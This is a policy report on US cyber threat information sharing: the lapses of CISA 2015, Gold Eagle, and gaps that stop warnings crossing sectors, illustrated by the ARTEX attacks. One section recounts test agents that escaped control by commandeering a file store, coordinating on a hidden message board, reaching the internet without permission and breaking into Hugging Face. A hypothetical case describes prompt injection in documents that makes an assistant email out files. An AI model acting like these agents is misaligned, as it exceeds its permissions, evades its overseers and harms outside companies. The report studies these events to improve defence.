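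Companies could still share information during a lapse if other laws allowed it, but the Act protected only what they had shared before the lapse. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* told companies that sharing was as valuable as before but the "risk calculus" had changed. CISA said its automated system for exchanging indicators would keep running, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025).

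The law signed in February 2026 renewed the Act retroactively from its original expiry, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A company that shared an indicator in October 2025 therefore now seems to be protected, although its lawyers could not have counted on that when they approved sharing it.

### The dispute over renewal

On 22 July 2026 the House passed a ten-year renewal of the Act, through 2035, as Section 1706 of the annual defence bill. The section would also define AI and have the government update its procedures for sharing. MeriTalk reports that it would require the government to keep the ability to share indicators in real time and to offer technical help to the organisations that use them. The definition of AI may remove some doubts, but it wouldn't make copying a model a cybersecurity threat unless Congress also changed what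 counts as a threat.

Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, has blocked any long-term renewal. He wants an amendment that would bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills to extend the Act through fiscal year 2035, one of them without any changes. Peters has accused Paul of confusing the law, often called "CISA 2015", with the agency CISA, whose contacts with social media companies during the Biden administration angered Paul.

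The Act lets organisations exchange information about threats, and its definition of a threat already excludes actions that the First Amendment protects, so it has little to do with Paul's complaint. But a bill with broad support is a good place to attach a demand, and Paul says he has had this amendment for more than two years.

The defence bill has run into trouble for other reasons. On 14 July a Senate vote to open debate on its version failed, 50 to 46, because Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the size of the budget. By early December, some lawmakers feared the bill might fail for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026).

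As of 4 December, Congress had not extended the Act. On 3 December, Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a Senate vote on a package that would fund the government after 11 December and might include the defence bill. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reported that negotiators were still working on the text.

If the package includes the defence bill with Section 1706 intact, the Act will last until 2035. If it only funds the government, Congress could add another short extension, as it did in each earlier spending law. The White House has suggested that the funding run until 31 March, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. If Congress passes neither, the Act will lapse a third time.

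Paul's veto may end soon. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored Peters's original ten-year bill, is expected to lead the committee. Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal of the current text, so that Congress has time to update the definitions for AI. A ten-year renewal would give companies more certainty, but it would remove the deadline that might make Congress update them.

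### Civil-liberties objections

Privacy was a main concern when Congress debated the Act in 2015. Senators worried about what personal information the programme might collect and how officials might use it. Since then, inspectors general have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service.

That record is more reassuring for addresses than for prompts, because CISA's automated system mostly carries technical indicators from government agencies. An AI developer's evidence often consists of what people typed, which can include their health, their politics or their employer's plans. The duty to remove personal information applies only to details that aren't directly related to the threat, and a suspect's name is directly related. If a journalist tests whether a chatbot will explain how to hack a water plant, and the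 developer mistakes her for an attacker, the developer could send her name and questions to the government without breaching that duty. State and local police could then use the information for the law-enforcement purposes that the Act lists.

If Congress widened the definition of a threat to cover every attempt to get past a model's safeguards, many more conversations like hers would qualify. The exception for First Amendment activity might protect her, but the developer would decide whether it applied, probably in a hurry.

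Guariglia (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told a House hearing in June that high costs used to limit surveillance, because tracking one person took many people's work, and that AI can now combine scattered data to reveal intimate details of someone's life. He also said that excessive secrecy, including overbroad protection for vendors' commercial information, hides risks from Congress and the public. He was talking about the government's use of AI in general, but both points apply to the Act. A resident could not use a public records request to get a warning from the state about an AI system that had leaked her records.

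Companies are more willing to share information when their identities stay secret, so ending that secrecy completely would probably do more harm than good. Congress could instead require the government to publish what it learns about a flaw once a fix exists, without naming the company that reported it. Guariglia wants the government to disclose newly discovered vulnerabilities and help fix them, because cheap AI tools make it likely that someone else will soon find the same flaw.

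### What the lapses can show

On 1 November 2026, 35 business associations representing banks, airlines, hospitals, water utilities and other industries wrote to the leaders of the congressional armed services committees in support of Section 1706. They said that the speed of sharing "depends on the legal certainty" that the Act provides. Their view deserves some weight because their members know what company lawyers advise. But companies benefit from protection against lawsuits whether or not it makes them share more, and signing a letter takes little effort.

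Wiley's article gives a more specific example, saying that the Act enabled a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into US telecommunications networks. As evidence it quotes an FBI official, who credited the industry with "inviting FBI technical teams in". He said this on 16 October 2025, when the Act had lapsed, though much of the work he was praising would have come earlier. A company with Chinese spies in its network has strong reasons to call the FBI anyway, so his remark shows that the companies cooperated but not whether they would have done so without the Act.

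Daniel is in the best position to see whether sharing changed after the Act's long-term authority ended, and he told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change." He supports renewal, so he has no obvious reason to play down the effect. But the Alliance requires its members to contribute, and much of what they send is ordinary indicators, which the Act covers best. His experience is therefore much weaker evidence of whether a developer's lawyers would approve a report on a runaway agent.

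The six-week lapse was also a weak test for several reasons.

- Sharing runs on contracts and automatic connections, and few companies would rewrite these for what might be a short gap. Most observers expected Congress to restore the law, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA 2015 Lapse Leaves US Cybersecurity Exposed*.
- Lawsuits take months or years to prepare, so six quiet weeks don't show that the risk was small.
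- The lapse coincided with a government shutdown. If companies had sent less to the government in October 2025, it would have been hard to tell whether they feared lawsuits or couldn't reach anyone.
- Companies may have hoped that Congress would renew the protections retroactively, as it eventually did.

We would learn more from a lapse of two years, though nobody should want one. Nathaniel Jones, a former CISA section chief who now works for the security company Darktrace, said in October 2025 that a lengthy lapse would reduce sharing across the industry. Jones's prediction and Daniel's observation could both be right, because companies may keep sharing through a lapse of weeks but not one of years.

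Companies that haven't started sharing yet would be a more useful case to look at. Daniel thinks the Act's uncertain status may have discouraged new organisations from starting or expanding their sharing. AI developers are in that position because many of their arrangements are new or still being planned. A start-up that wants to join the Frontier Model Forum's trial will get legal advice first, whereas a company that has exchanged addresses for ten years can continue out of habit.

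The Forum's history gives evidence on both sides. The Act was in force throughout the year the Forum's members spent negotiating their agreement, which suggests that it left many of their questions unanswered, though they also had trade secrets to worry about. Yet three members reportedly share ways of detecting distillation, which has some of the weakest protection under the Act. They may have decided that a detection method is a defensive measure, or that the risk was worth taking.

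The example of the two rivals, which uses invented numbers, shows how legal risk could matter. Sharing lasted there if a company valued a gain in the next round at 0.46 or more of the same gain now. Suppose that without legal protection each warning, which cost 3 to send, also carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of a lawsuit costing 200. That raises the average cost of a warning from 3 to 5, and the threshold from 0.46 to 0.67.

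| How the company values a gain one round away | With protection | Without protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 of a gain now | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| 0.6 | Shares | Stays silent |
| 0.8 | Shares | Shares |

Legal protection changes the decision only for the company in the middle row. It does not help the hospital in the same example, which has no warnings to offer the developer in return.

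GAO listed other barriers that agencies had reported for 2016 to 2022, while the Act was fully in force. The planned fixes were to make it easier to declassify parts of secret indicators, improve the quality and timeliness of the data, and update the instructions for connecting to the government's system. Protection from lawsuits would not have solved those problems. Daniel said CISA was sending fewer alerts in 2026, and he blamed cuts in staff and money.

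Legal protection therefore seems to decide whether companies share information in fewer cases than the trade groups suggest, but a disproportionate number of those cases probably involve AI developers. A lawyer's advice is most likely to change the decision of a company that wants to warn a competitor about a new kind of attack but can't tell whether the Act covers the warning. Clearer definitions would help that company more than a later expiry date for the Act.

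### Banks and Gold Eagle

Two days after the government launched Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by sharing flaws with the hub. The warning came even though the Act should clearly cover such sharing, because its list of indicators includes vulnerabilities.

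For example, suppose a bank's AI model finds a flaw in the bank's payment software on 1 March, and the bank reports it the same day. The software's maker needs six weeks to produce a fix. On 1 April an attacker uses the flaw to steal customers' records, and the customers sue. They can't sue over the report, but they can say that the bank knew about the danger for a month and kept using the software. The bank's internal emails would show the same thing, so the report may add little to the evidence, though it does give someone outside the bank a dated copy.

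The bank might also worry about its supervisors. The Treasury leads Gold Eagle and also houses the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The Act limits how regulators can use what a bank shares, but a bank that left a known flaw open for too long may have broken a rule. In that case, the protection for "lawful activity" might not help. Supervisors could also find the flaw in an ordinary inspection, without using the report.

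Staying out of Gold Eagle may carry its own risk. Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* says regulators may eventually take a view on whether banks participate or at least consider the clearinghouse's information. A bank could then face awkward questions either for reporting a flaw or for ignoring the clearinghouse.

The government launched Gold Eagle in July, eleven weeks before the Act was due to expire, even though officials said it depended on the Act's protections. Lawyers writing on Mondaq suggested that, if the Act expired or a company was unsure of its cover, the terms of participation or other government policies might provide some protection. Participation terms could keep the hub's staff from disclosing a report, but they couldn't stop a bank's customers from suing, since the customers never agreed to them. The terms could also differ between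 hubs, so a bank that reported to Gold Eagle and two private projects might need separate legal advice on each.

A bank that is still worried could report through FS-ISAC. The Congressional Research Service describes an arrangement in which companies share information among themselves and let their sector's organisation submit it to the government. FS-ISAC could leave out the bank's name, and Gold Eagle's analysts would still learn about the flaw. If they needed to know how the bank had set up the software, FS-ISAC would have to pass the question to the bank, which might add a day or two.

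## Where warnings fail to cross from one sector to another

A bank that reports a flaw through FS-ISAC can expect other banks to hear about it. A hospital or water company that uses the same software will hear only if someone forwards the warning, and that person has to know or guess that another sector needs it. Nobody seems to publish figures on how often warnings are passed between sectors. GAO's 2023 review comes closest, with a count of the ways federal agencies share threat information and the obstacles they meet.

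### What GAO counted

GAO collected documents from 14 federal agencies and seven non-federal organisations responsible for sharing threat information, and interviewed officials about the difficulties of sharing it. It listed the six obstacles that at least a third of these 21 bodies had identified. GAO then asked the agencies and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity policy, what they were doing about these obstacles. Thirteen of the 14 agencies had begun to address them.

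The agencies told GAO that they relied on 11 methods of sharing. CISA, the FBI, the Defense Department and the Energy Department each used at least six. The other ten agencies, including the Treasury, which is responsible for banking, and the Environmental Protection Agency, which is responsible for water, used five at most. Large banks can make up for this through FS-ISAC, but a small water company has fewer alternatives. The number of methods is a crude measure because it doesn't reflect how timely or useful each warning is.

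Only CISA and the FBI share information with all sixteen sectors. If the Energy Department learns of an attack on a power company's AI system that would also work on a hospital's, the warning has to reach the hospital through CISA, the FBI, the ISACs, or an official who happens to know someone at the health department.

GAO based its review on documents and interviews and did not follow any particular warning from its sender to its recipients, so the review doesn't show how many warnings get lost. It also dates from before AI agents could break into companies by themselves.

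Both of GAO's recommendations are still open. GAO first recommended that the National Cyber Director set ways to measure the results of eight information-sharing initiatives in the government's cybersecurity plan. For example, officials could count how many hospitals fixed a flaw after a warning instead of how many warnings they sent. The Director's office accepted GAO's finding but disagreed with the recommendation. In December 2024, however, its officials said they were working to include such measures in the plan for fiscal year 2026.

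GAO is still waiting for the CISA assessment called for in the second recommendation, which it lists as "partially addressed". CISA offered evidence of its briefings, including monthly classified ones for infrastructure companies and extra unclassified ones for the sector agencies, which are supposed to pass the contents on. GAO objects that CISA never compared these briefings with the methods already in use. The unclassified briefings also add a step, since a water company will learn what CISA said only if the Environmental Protection Agency passes it on.

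### Sector plans that don't rank AI risks

Someone who receives a warning about an AI system also needs to know which sectors use such systems and where a failure would do the most harm. The government tried to find this out through an executive order of October 2023, which required the lead agencies to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. The agencies submitted their first assessments by January 2024.

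GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 17 of these assessments, covering all sixteen sectors and one subsector, and found none complete. All identified uses of AI, such as monitoring surveillance cameras, but most did not fully identify the risks, and none measured both how much harm an event could do and how likely it was. Without both measurements, no agency could fully match defences to risks. The agencies said they had only 90 days, and the Department of Homeland Security's guidance did not cover everything GAO was looking for.

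Suppose a CISA analyst learns that attackers can blind an AI system that monitors camera feeds. The analyst could use the 2024 assessments to find out which sectors use such systems, but the assessments would be much less help in deciding whether to warn dams or shopping centres first.

The department agreed to improve its guidance, and a new template in August 2024 filled some of the gaps. The work stopped after President Trump ordered a review of federal preparedness policy in March 2025. The department says it can't develop any sector risk assessments until that review ends. It now expects to carry out GAO's recommendation by 31 March 2027, more than two years after GAO made it.

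### Hugging Face, day by day

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a rare case that shows how fast a warning moves, because Hugging Face and OpenAI have both described what they knew and when. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The "file store" is Artifactory, software that OpenAI used to supply its test agents with approved programs.

| Date (2026) | Who learned or did what |
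| --- | --- |
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board that agents have improvised in the file store, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI's staff to one of its hacking tests; they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After the file store breaks down, staff find that agents have taken control of it, and take it offline |
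| 6 July | OpenAI reports the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the file store |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads staff to the tests, and they begin stopping them within six hours |
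| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts Hugging Face; the two companies realise they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 5 August | OpenAI presents a timeline at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their findings |

Hugging Face learned who had attacked it a week after the attack ended, and 23 days after OpenAI's staff first traced suspicious activity to the tests. In its announcement, Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so it noticed much faster than OpenAI did. By then it had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It did not yet know that the agents belonged to OpenAI, a company it did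 business with.

When OpenAI and Hugging Face spoke on 17 July, OpenAI was asking the same question as any other worried customer. (Willison, working from the Black Hat talk, dates the conversation to the 16th.) When the companies spoke again on 20 July, Hugging Face said that it had found the name of OpenAI's file store in its own investigation, along with an outside account the agents had used for storage. Nobody has said when Hugging Face found that name. If it already had the name on the 17th, the two companies could have worked out what had happened three days earlier by sharing what they knew.

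The agents had left Hugging Face by then but were still active at OpenAI. On 19 July they used a recently published software flaw to spread further through its systems. Agents in another test also found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the file store. If OpenAI had stopped its tests on the 17th, it would probably have avoided both.

The companies finally connected the two investigations by comparing credentials, a server name and an account name, the kind of indicators that ISACs have shared for decades. If Hugging Face had put them in a shared feed on 16 July, OpenAI's security software might have identified the server as OpenAI's the same day. That assumes OpenAI subscribed to the feed and searched for its own addresses as well as for attackers. It also assumes Hugging Face would have wanted to name a customer's server as a suspect, which its lawyers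 might well have advised against.

The earlier delay happened inside OpenAI. The company says that when staff repaired the file store on 5 and 6 July, the leaders of incident response didn't realise what the agents' message board meant, although another team had seen one in use in May. The only outside company OpenAI says it told at that point was JFrog, which it told about the flaw in the file store. OpenAI could have warned others that agents under test were looking for a way out, and might try other companies' services, only if someone there had understood the near miss.

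Outside investigators did not check the days that matter most for information sharing. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's page on the investigation (2026) gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods ended before Hugging Face's announcement, so the account of how the companies found each other relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements. Hugging Face's public statements do not seem to contradict it.

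Other AI developers got the full findings 60 days after the alert of 27 June. This wasn't unusually slow. CNA reported in November that OpenAI and other AI companies had since disclosed a series of similar escapes, often weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

### ARTEX

Hugging Face needed to find the one company that knew the answer. When the hacking tool ARTEX spread, by contrast, many companies in many sectors needed the same warning.

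ARTEX is a program for penetration testing, in which a company has someone attack its systems to find weak points. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, an operator gives the program a target and an objective, and it divides the work among several AI agents. It has no AI model of its own and connects to others, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese model DeepSeek.

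Criminals were using it by August, according to the FBI. At the start of October, a series of South Korean banks and lenders announced thefts of customers' data. On 2 October, a day after Shinhan Bank's announcement, the country's Financial Services Commission held an emergency meeting and told firms to share the attackers' addresses and records of attempted intrusions with government agencies, including the national internet security agency (Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI hackers target Korea's banks, trigger industrywide security review*). By about 4 October, the Financial Supervisory Service had sent the addresses to some 500 financial firms and ordered them to check their systems and report back by the following Thursday.

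An American ISAC can send its members a list of addresses but can't order them, as the Korean warning did, to report whether they found anything. The Korean warning also went beyond the big banks. Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks* reports that the attacks had spread to savings banks and consumer lenders, which the country's Banking Act doesn't govern. Welcome Savings Bank found a leak through an internal review on 3 October, though it isn't clear whether the alert prompted the review.

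The large banks needed the help too. Shinhan took more than 15 hours to detect its breach, Hana almost 42 and KB Kookmin almost 68.

The warning is harder to trace outside finance. The internet security agency could have passed the addresses to hospitals or manufacturers, but the press accounts don't mention it doing so, and the addresses would have gone stale quickly anyway. The useful lesson was that the attackers had targeted neglected systems, such as a website for loan brokers, a sales-support system and an app for employees, rather than the banks' core systems. A company in any sector with a neglected supplier website could have acted on that.

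Microsoft said on 21 October that a second group, the Chinese-linked Storm-0940, had already used ARTEX to compromise ConnectWise, an IT services company, and had gone after its customers. CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* lists targets in energy, law, chemicals, the media, defence and about a dozen other fields. Attacks on a shared supplier are especially hard for sector centres to spot, because each centre sees only a few odd logins among its own members while the supplier's customers as a whole are under attack.

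The FBI published its warning about ARTEX on 13 November, six weeks after the emergency meeting in Seoul and 23 days after Microsoft's announcement. The warning did cross sectors, naming banks, government, energy, health care, manufacturing and telecommunications, among others. The FBI repeated the lesson about overlooked systems, added supplier portals and old services to the list, and asked victims for evidence (Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*).

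The length of the delay depends partly on when the FBI learned of the misuse and which warnings one counts. The FBI may have learned only later about the misuse in August, and it may have warned some companies privately before November. Readers of the Korean press could have known the tool's name by 7 October, and companies with a good security vendor had Microsoft's analysis on 21 October. A county hospital that relied on official notices would have waited until mid-November. Some of the attacks went from first targeting to high-level access in under three hours, so even a two-day delay would have been too long for the organisations hit first. The November warning was still useful to everyone else. The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version are still in circulation, and the security company Check Point counted 1,608 ARTEX control panels open to the internet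 in November.

### What is confirmed about the ARTEX attacks

iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists four sets of intrusions. They don't all rest on equally good evidence.

| Reported intrusion | Who links it to ARTEX | What is unconfirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks and lenders in South Korea, with data on about 67,000 people stolen | The FBI and the security company CrowdStrike | Who did it |
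| ConnectWise and its customers | Microsoft | How the attackers got ConnectWise's credentials, and how many customers they compromised |
| More than 90 South Korean organisations, with about 8.2 million records stolen | South Korean police, who arrested seven suspects | How many of the attacks used ARTEX, since the account says "mostly" |
| More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | CrowdStrike, which blames a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda | How many the group got into, beyond the nine or more that CrowdStrike counts |

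Investigators of the Korean bank hacks had found traces of ARTEX by 7 October but had not identified the attacker. In The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), a Korean security professor warned against blaming China just because the tool was Chinese. CrowdStrike later said the suspect was probably a 26-year-old in China who had also used Anthropic's Claude Code. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike had moderate confidence, based on the choice of tool and on prompts written in Chinese, that the attacker was a financially motivated Chinese speaker.

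iAfrica attributes the total of 67,000 affected people to Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana, but those three banks reported fewer than 26,000 affected customers between them. Yegaram Savings Bank, a smaller lender, reported about 40,000, so the total almost certainly includes the lenders outside the main banking system.

In the ConnectWise case, the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the FBI notice. Microsoft says only that the attackers attempted to sign in to that many. The security firm Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 by 16 October, and a day later it counted more than 300 successes among almost 1,000 environments with activity from the attackers' address, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. An ISAC that told its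 members "2,250 organisations breached" would have frightened many where the attackers had only tried to sign in.

Access to the attackers' prompts is another reason that warnings about ARTEX spread poorly. The company running the model is best placed to see them, but the FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's cheaper ones, because they worked well, cost little and did not refuse requests described as penetration tests. DeepSeek isn't a member of the Frontier Model Forum, and no US sector centre has publicly named it as a member. The evidence most likely to identify an attacker early may therefore be held by a company outside the American channels for sharing warnings.

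### One flaw, three customers

A hypothetical case shows where each channel would stop passing on a warning. A small software company sells an AI assistant that reads incoming documents and forwards them to the right person. A bank uses it for loan applications, a hospital for referral letters and a town's water utility for contractors' invoices. The bank and the hospital use the online version. The utility runs a copy on its own computer, but that copy sends text to the same AI model. None of the three knows that the other two are customers.

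A criminal starts sending documents that contain a hidden instruction, which an AI assistant follows by emailing him other people's files. Staff at a bank notice on Monday and phone the software company the same day. On Wednesday, the bank's lawyers approve a report to FS-ISAC.

| Channel | How far the warning gets | Where it stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bank's phone call | The software company, on Monday | The company tells only customers whose files it knows have leaked |
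| FS-ISAC | Other banks, on Thursday, marked TLP:AMBER | FS-ISAC needs the bank's permission to send it to other centres |
| Health-ISAC | The hospital, the following Tuesday, once the bank has agreed | The hospital's security staff have to find out which department bought the assistant |
| WaterISAC | Its members, the same Tuesday | The utility has never joined |
| Gold Eagle | Its analysts, who check the report and contact the software company | A product with a few hundred customers ranks below flaws in software that millions use |
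| MITRE ATLAS | Anyone who looks, perhaps some months later | Nobody at the utility reads it |
| The AI model's developer | The developer, if the software company tells it, then perhaps other members of the Frontier Model Forum | No customer hears anything |
| Reporting laws | Nobody | CIRCIA isn't in force, and California's law covers far worse incidents at much larger companies |

Only the software company knows that all three organisations are customers. Anyone else has to publish a warning widely and hope that it reaches them. The company could warn them all in an afternoon by emailing its customer list, but a candid email might drive some customers away, and in this example its contracts require it to notify customers only after a leak that it knows about.

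Suppose the company repairs the online version on the second Monday, before most of the warnings arrive, so that the assistant can no longer send files without a person's approval. This protects the hospital a day before it hears about the problem. The hospital still needs the warning, because the assistant may have been emailing patients' letters for weeks, and the hospital has to find out which letters were sent and tell the patients. If the channel carried only fixes, the hospital wouldn't know to do this.

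The water utility is worse off. Its copy of the assistant doesn't update itself, and the email about the update goes to an employee who left last year. Its best hope is that the AI model's developer trains its filter to recognise the hidden instruction. The utility's copy would then stop following the instruction, though nobody at the utility would know why, and the protection would last only until the criminal reworded the instruction.

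The hospital could have heard on Thursday or Friday instead of the following Tuesday if the bank had marked the report TLP:GREEN or added a sentence allowing FS-ISAC to share it with other ISACs. Naming the product and version would also save time, because hospital staff warned only about "an AI document assistant" would have to search every department for something that might match.

Suppose the utility notices first. Its only IT person sees some odd outgoing emails, assumes that somebody set up the assistant badly and switches the feature off. The utility considers the problem solved, but the bank and the hospital go on leaking files, although the utility had the first evidence. Most discussion of small operators is about getting warnings to them, but they will sometimes see an attack before anyone else, particularly if attackers practise on them first.

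### The gaps

A classified warning may reach the right company but go no further. Suppose the security chief of a power company hears at one of CISA's monthly classified briefings that a foreign group is preparing to attack companies through a particular AI scheduling tool. She can have the tool switched off, but she can't tell the engineers why, and they may quietly switch it back on if they find its replacement inconvenient. She can't warn a hospital that uses the same tool either. She would first have to ask CISA for a version she could pass on.

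Warnings often fail to reach foreign partners because nobody has the job of sending them. Korea's regulator had a duty to Korean financial firms and fulfilled it well. American and European banks use similar broker websites and staff apps, but they learned about the attacks mainly from newspapers and security companies. Global firms do better, because a vendor such as CrowdStrike or Microsoft can see the same tool in several countries, and FS-ISAC has members in many of them. The companies that miss these warnings are mostly those that operate in one country and buy no threat intelligence.

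Several of these gaps can affect the same organization. For example, at least four apply to a small water company outside the United States that has a near miss with an American AI product.

| Gap | What happens to the warning | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sectors with weak centres | The sector has no ISAC, or its federal agency has few ways to pass the warning on | GAO found that ten of 14 agencies used fewer than half of the 11 sharing methods, though this doesn't measure how well they used them |
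| Small operators | It reaches the sector's centre, but the operator isn't a member or has nobody to act on it | MS-ISAC lost almost 13,000 members after its federal funding ended; nobody has counted the warnings they missed |
| AI developers outside the sector system | The victim's evidence and the developer's evidence stay apart | Hugging Face and OpenAI took four days after the public announcement to realise that they had the same incident |
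| Near misses | It stays inside the company, sometimes inside one team | OpenAI traced an alert to its tests on 27 June, and other developers learned of it in August |
| Classified material | It reaches people with security clearances, who can't repeat it | GAO lists this among the obstacles, but there is little public evidence of particular warnings that failed this way |
| Foreign partners | A national regulator warns its own firms, and others wait for the press or a vendor | Six weeks passed between Korea's emergency meeting and the FBI's public notice on ARTEX, though the FBI may have warned some companies earlier |

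## What convening the parties can do

Some of these gaps exist because people with a warning don't know whom to call, or haven't agreed in advance what they may say. Agencies and industry bodies try to fix this by bringing the parties together in exercises, working groups and councils.

A meeting can produce an agreed procedure, such as a list of what to report and where to send it. It can also build personal trust, so that a security chief feels able to phone a rival about something embarrassing, or start a standing channel that continues after its founders change jobs. Achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Participants can write a sensible procedure in a day and never use it, and a council can meet for years without its members speaking candidly.

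### Two exercises on AI incidents

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's forum for working with companies and foreign partners, held two tabletop exercises on AI in 2024, in which people talked through an invented emergency without touching real systems. The first simulated attacks on systems that use AI and brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry, according to AppSec Adventures' *CISA and JCDC Conduct AI Cybersecurity Tabletop Exercise* (2025). Microsoft and Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, hosted the exercises. CISA says about 150 specialists took part across both, so the second was probably larger.

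According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to see how companies would respond to a multistage AI incident, what information they could usefully share with one another and the government, and where their plans fell short. It also wanted to capture information beyond that needed for a conventional cyber incident. For an attack on an AI assistant, that might include the model version and the documents the assistant had read.

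In the second exercise, CISA tested a draft of its information-sharing guide with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were building AI into their work. These two groups seldom meet in the sector system, so bringing them together was probably the most useful feature of the exercises.

It is hard to tell what the participants learned. CISA said it would put the lessons into the guide, but its summary of the exercises doesn't describe any mistakes that participants made. Companies that weren't there would have learned most from those mistakes. The exercises may also have built some trust among the participants, but two meetings are a small start, and CISA has since lost many of its staff.

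### The AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook

CISA published the JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025 for companies that build, supply or use AI systems. The playbook describes how they can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities, and what CISA may do after receiving a report.

An opinion piece in CyberScoop praised the playbook's checklist of what to share and suggested additions. A checklist is useful because the people handling an incident are busy and may not know which details others need. It can also shorten legal review. In the example of the document assistant that leaked files, the bank's lawyers took two days to approve a report. If they had agreed in advance which checklist items the bank could normally share, they might have had to check only the unusual ones.

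The explanation of CISA's response is less helpful to a company deciding whether to report, because CISA describes only actions it "may take" and promises none of them. A company would have a better reason to report if it knew, for example, that an analyst would reply within a day or that CISA would send the ISACs a version of the report without names.

There is little public evidence that companies have used the playbook. Jen Easterly, CISA's director at the time, said the agency would update it regularly, but CISA doesn't seem to have published a new edition or said how many reports followed the checklist. The reports would be confidential, so companies may have used the playbook without anyone outside knowing.

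The Hugging Face break-in came 18 months after publication and was a good opportunity to use it, but neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI seems to have said it did so.

CISA's announcement of the playbook included statements of support from Cisco, HiddenLayer, Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI and Stability AI. All but Stability AI sell security products, which suggests that security vendors were the keenest to be associated with the playbook. Operators may still have influenced it, since CISA tested the draft with some of them.

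### Rehearsing the Hugging Face break-in

An exercise based on the events of July 2026 would simulate an attack carried out by an AI system without its developer's knowledge, rather than an attack on an AI system.

The organisers could put a developer, a company that hosts models, a software maker and a hospital in separate rooms, and hand each group cards with the evidence its counterpart in a real incident would have had. The developer would get an alert about odd activity in a test, then news that its file store had broken down. A few cards later, the hosting company would find stolen credentials and the name of an unfamiliar server. After each card, the organisers would ask every group whom it would tell and what it would say.

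The developer's staff might decide to tell only the maker of the file store, as OpenAI did. The hosting company might hesitate to name the server because it could belong to a customer. Both would then see how long they had each held information that matched the other's. A cheap remedy would be for each developer to publish a 24-hour contact for anyone who suspects that its models have attacked them.

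However, people in an exercise know that every card matters. In June, OpenAI's staff saw a real alert and let the tests continue. An exercise can improve what people do once they suspect something serious, but it is much less effective at teaching them to recognise one serious alert among hundreds of harmless ones.

### The council that met in private

Companies also need a place to discuss weaknesses with officials before an emergency. The Federal Advisory Committee Act makes this difficult because it generally requires groups that advise the government to meet in public, where a pipeline company, for example, could not safely describe an unrepaired weakness.

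The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) on 24 March 2006 and exempted it from that law, according to DHS's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2023). According to CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)*, each sector's companies and trade associations organised and governed their own "sector coordinating council", and the federal, state and local agencies responsible for the sector formed a matching government council. The two councils could meet together.

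In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA employee describes the effects of the exemption. The councils could meet privately and at short notice, choose members for their expertise instead of balancing different public interests, and skip the usual public records of meetings. People could still request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, though many participants apparently misunderstood this.

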